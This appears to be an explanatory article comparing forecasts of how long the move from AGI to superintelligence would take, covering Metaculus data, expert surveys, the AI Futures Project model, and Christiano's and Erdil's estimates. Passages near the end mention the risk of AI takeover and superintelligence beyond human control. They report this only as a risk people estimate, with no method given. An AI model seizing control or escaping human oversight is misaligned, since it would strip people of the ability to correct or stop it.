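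The median for the oracle may be shorter because answering questions is easier than acting in the world. But the two questions also attract different forecasters, and when the group is small, the results can change a lot if a few people join or change their minds. Between March and October 2025, the upper quartile for the oracle rose from about 8 years to 13, while the number of forecasters rose from 233 to 240.

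A transition within a day therefore got a probability of between 1% and 3%. This comes from the combined forecasts and is not the share of forecasters who expect such a transition. Some of this probability may have little to do with sudden self-improvement. For example, if developers lost interest in old Atari games and nobody ran the *Montezuma's Revenge* test for weak AGI until a superintelligence existed, the measured interval would be close to zero even if progress had been gradual.

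The change in the median between November 2024 and July 2025 probably wasn't caused by changes in forecast AGI dates. Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was almost the same in November 2024 (2 October 2027) and October 2025 (27 September 2027).

### What AI experts said in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely superintelligence was to arrive within two years and within 30 years of machines that could do most human professions. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years.

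Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. They came from four groups with quite different views:

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
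| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

People at the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall 75%, because they sent 42% of the replies. They had chosen to attend a meeting about AGI, and they responded at a much higher rate than the most-cited authors. Those authors gave superintelligence within 30 years a 50% chance.

The Metaculus forecasters expected a much faster transition than the surveyed experts. In July 2025 they gave a 75% chance of superintelligence within ten years of weak AGI, while the experts had given the same chance of it within 30 years. For superintelligence within two years, the Metaculus figure was between 25% and 50%, compared with the experts' 10%. The gap in opinion is probably wider than that, because weak AGI is a lower starting point than a machine that can do most professions. AI advanced enormously in the 12 years between the two forecasts,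 and people who volunteer to forecast AI on a website may be unusually optimistic about its pace.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the simpler takeoff calculation behind *AI 2027*. It measures takeoff from the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI then has to acquire *research taste*, the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once its taste matches the best human's, it is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the fastest simulations, going from SAR to superintelligence takes a few months. In others, progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

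With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these chances to 30% and 60% for his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making hardware, which he thought could matter even within a year. It also leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

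His adjustment lowers the median from more than three years to less than three, so the estimate depends heavily on a few intuitive corrections. Daniel Kokotajlo also adjusted towards faster takeoffs. He considered the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on the date of AGI, because so few people had studied takeoff.

For the same model, 一色 (2026), who edits the Japanese technology site Deep Insider, reports representative dates of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates are three years and two months apart, and a reader might take that gap as the interval the model predicts.

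### Why subtracting median dates goes wrong

That subtraction can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2032 | 2040 | 8 years |
| C | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |
| Median of the column | 2032 | 2040 | 1 year |

The median dates are eight years apart because both come from future B, the only one with a slow takeoff. The forecaster gives a two-in-three chance that takeoff lasts only a year, so the median interval is one year.

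Subtracting median dates can also make the interval look too short. If AGI and superintelligence came in 2028 and 2036 in the first future, 2034 and 2035 in the second, and 2035 and 2043 in the third, the median dates would be 2034 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence. Those medians are two years apart, but two of the three intervals are eight years long.

Averages don't have this problem. In the first example, the average dates are 2035 and a third of the way through 2038, and the average interval is also three and a third years. But a forecaster who thinks superintelligence might never arrive can't give an average date for it, which is one reason people publish medians.

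Adding medians fails for the same reason. In October 2025, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weak AGI and 32.6 months from then to superintelligence. Adding them gives June 2030, but that need not be any forecaster's median date for superintelligence, or the crowd's. About 1,700 people had forecast the date, but only 332 had forecast the interval.

The dates don't show how the interval depends on when AGI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoff tends to be faster if AGI arrives early. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because if AGI took longer, companies would have built up huge amounts of computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. Two forecasters who publish the same median dates could therefore expect very different takeoff lengths if AGI came next year.

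### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier after METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies choose to slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, their milestone closest to strict AGI, will arrive before 2028.

The change was large even for a group that often revises its forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Even with his inputs, which were the group's most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. The group now takes that 1.7 figure from METR's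 study.

Lifland and colleagues dated the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
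| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Most of the simple methods extend a trend without allowing for further automation, so they can't show how long AI would take to get from SAR to superintelligence.

The forecasts can still help estimate the interval. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by then. If TED-AI never comes before an SAR, then TED-AI has also arrived in five out of seven of the futures with an SAR by that date. The two milestones would be less than a year apart in most of these futures. The 70% is only illustrative, since "probably" could mean a range of probabilities. The result also covers only the step from automated research to roughly strict AGI, which comes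 before the takeoff period that starts at strict AGI.

Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI software can keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. They infer from this that an SAR would arrive sometime in 2027. If superintelligence came in November 2027, it would follow the SAR by ten months at most. The gap could be much shorter, but neither the toy model nor the dates in the table suggest a transition within days.

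Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes too far. On his blog, thezvi, he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns against expecting full superintelligence that year.

### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Christiano gave a short forecast for a defender of gradual takeoff in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He said there was "something like maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if developers didn't slow down. By superintelligence he seems to mean systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling.

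The year in his forecast runs from November 2026, not from the arrival of AGI. But if AGI did not yet exist when he spoke, superintelligence by November 2027 would mean that less than a year separated the two. His forecast therefore implies at least a one-in-three chance of an interval that short, provided nobody slows down. The chance could be much higher, because AGI could also arrive later and still be followed by superintelligence within a year.

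He also described a path to superintelligence that doesn't require progress to accelerate sharply. In a lecture reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that progress at the pace seen since 2018 could, within four years, produce billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything.

He discussed the risk that AI takes over in the first of the same lectures, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces in full. He knew of no quantitative model of that risk and no set of similar past events, and he said, "Any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion." The same caution seems right for his forecast of superintelligence.

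Most people who worry about AI takeover still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls warnings of disaster within six months outliers. It also reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. METR's study was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project revised its dates, so the new dates lose much of their support if Anthropic turns out to be unusual.

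### What a sceptic expects

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance of runaway improvement in AI software within the next three years, with hardware and data roughly fixed. Kokotajlo, who debated him in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

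Erdil describes such an explosion as fast, something like ten years of progress in six months. But he thinks the present evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that it will happen at all.

This can make medians exaggerate disagreement. Suppose two people agree that takeoff would last six months with a software explosion and ten years without one. One gives the explosion a 55% chance and has a median of six months. The other gives it 45% and has a median of ten years. Their full forecasts would show how little they disagree, since each would have one cluster around six months and another around ten years. The wide spread between quartiles on Metaculus could partly reflect a similar split.

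Naam objects to the data behind the shortest forecasts. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared those forecasts with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. This supports his earlier point about real research tasks, but it has less bearing on how quickly AI would improve after AGI, which by definition could do those tasks too.

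### How comparable are these forecasts?

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result | Assumed mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| casens, July 2025 | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | Median of 30 months | Any |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | AI that can do most professions | AI far better than everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Any |
| Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Mainly automated AI research |
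| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within 1 year | Mainly automated AI research |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | Runaway software progress | 10–20% within 3 years | Software only |

Three of these sources give similar chances of an interval shorter than a year. Metaculus gave about 25% in November 2024, when its lower quartile was almost exactly 12 months, Lifland gives 30%, and Christiano gives about 33%. Lifland's forecast starts from an automated coder, which would probably come before AGI, so his chance of less than a year from AGI itself must be higher than 30%. Christiano's figure is also only a minimum for the interval from AGI, and it assumes that nobody slows down. The similar numbers are therefore weak evidence that these forecasters agree.

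None of these forecasters has a record on this question, because no AGI has yet led to a superintelligence. The Metaculus question may stay open until 2150. Todd (2026) examined forecasters' recent record on AI capabilities over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

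That record is a reason to take early dates for AGI more seriously, but it doesn't show whether forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence are too long or too short. If both arrive five years earlier than someone predicted, the time between them is still what that person predicted.
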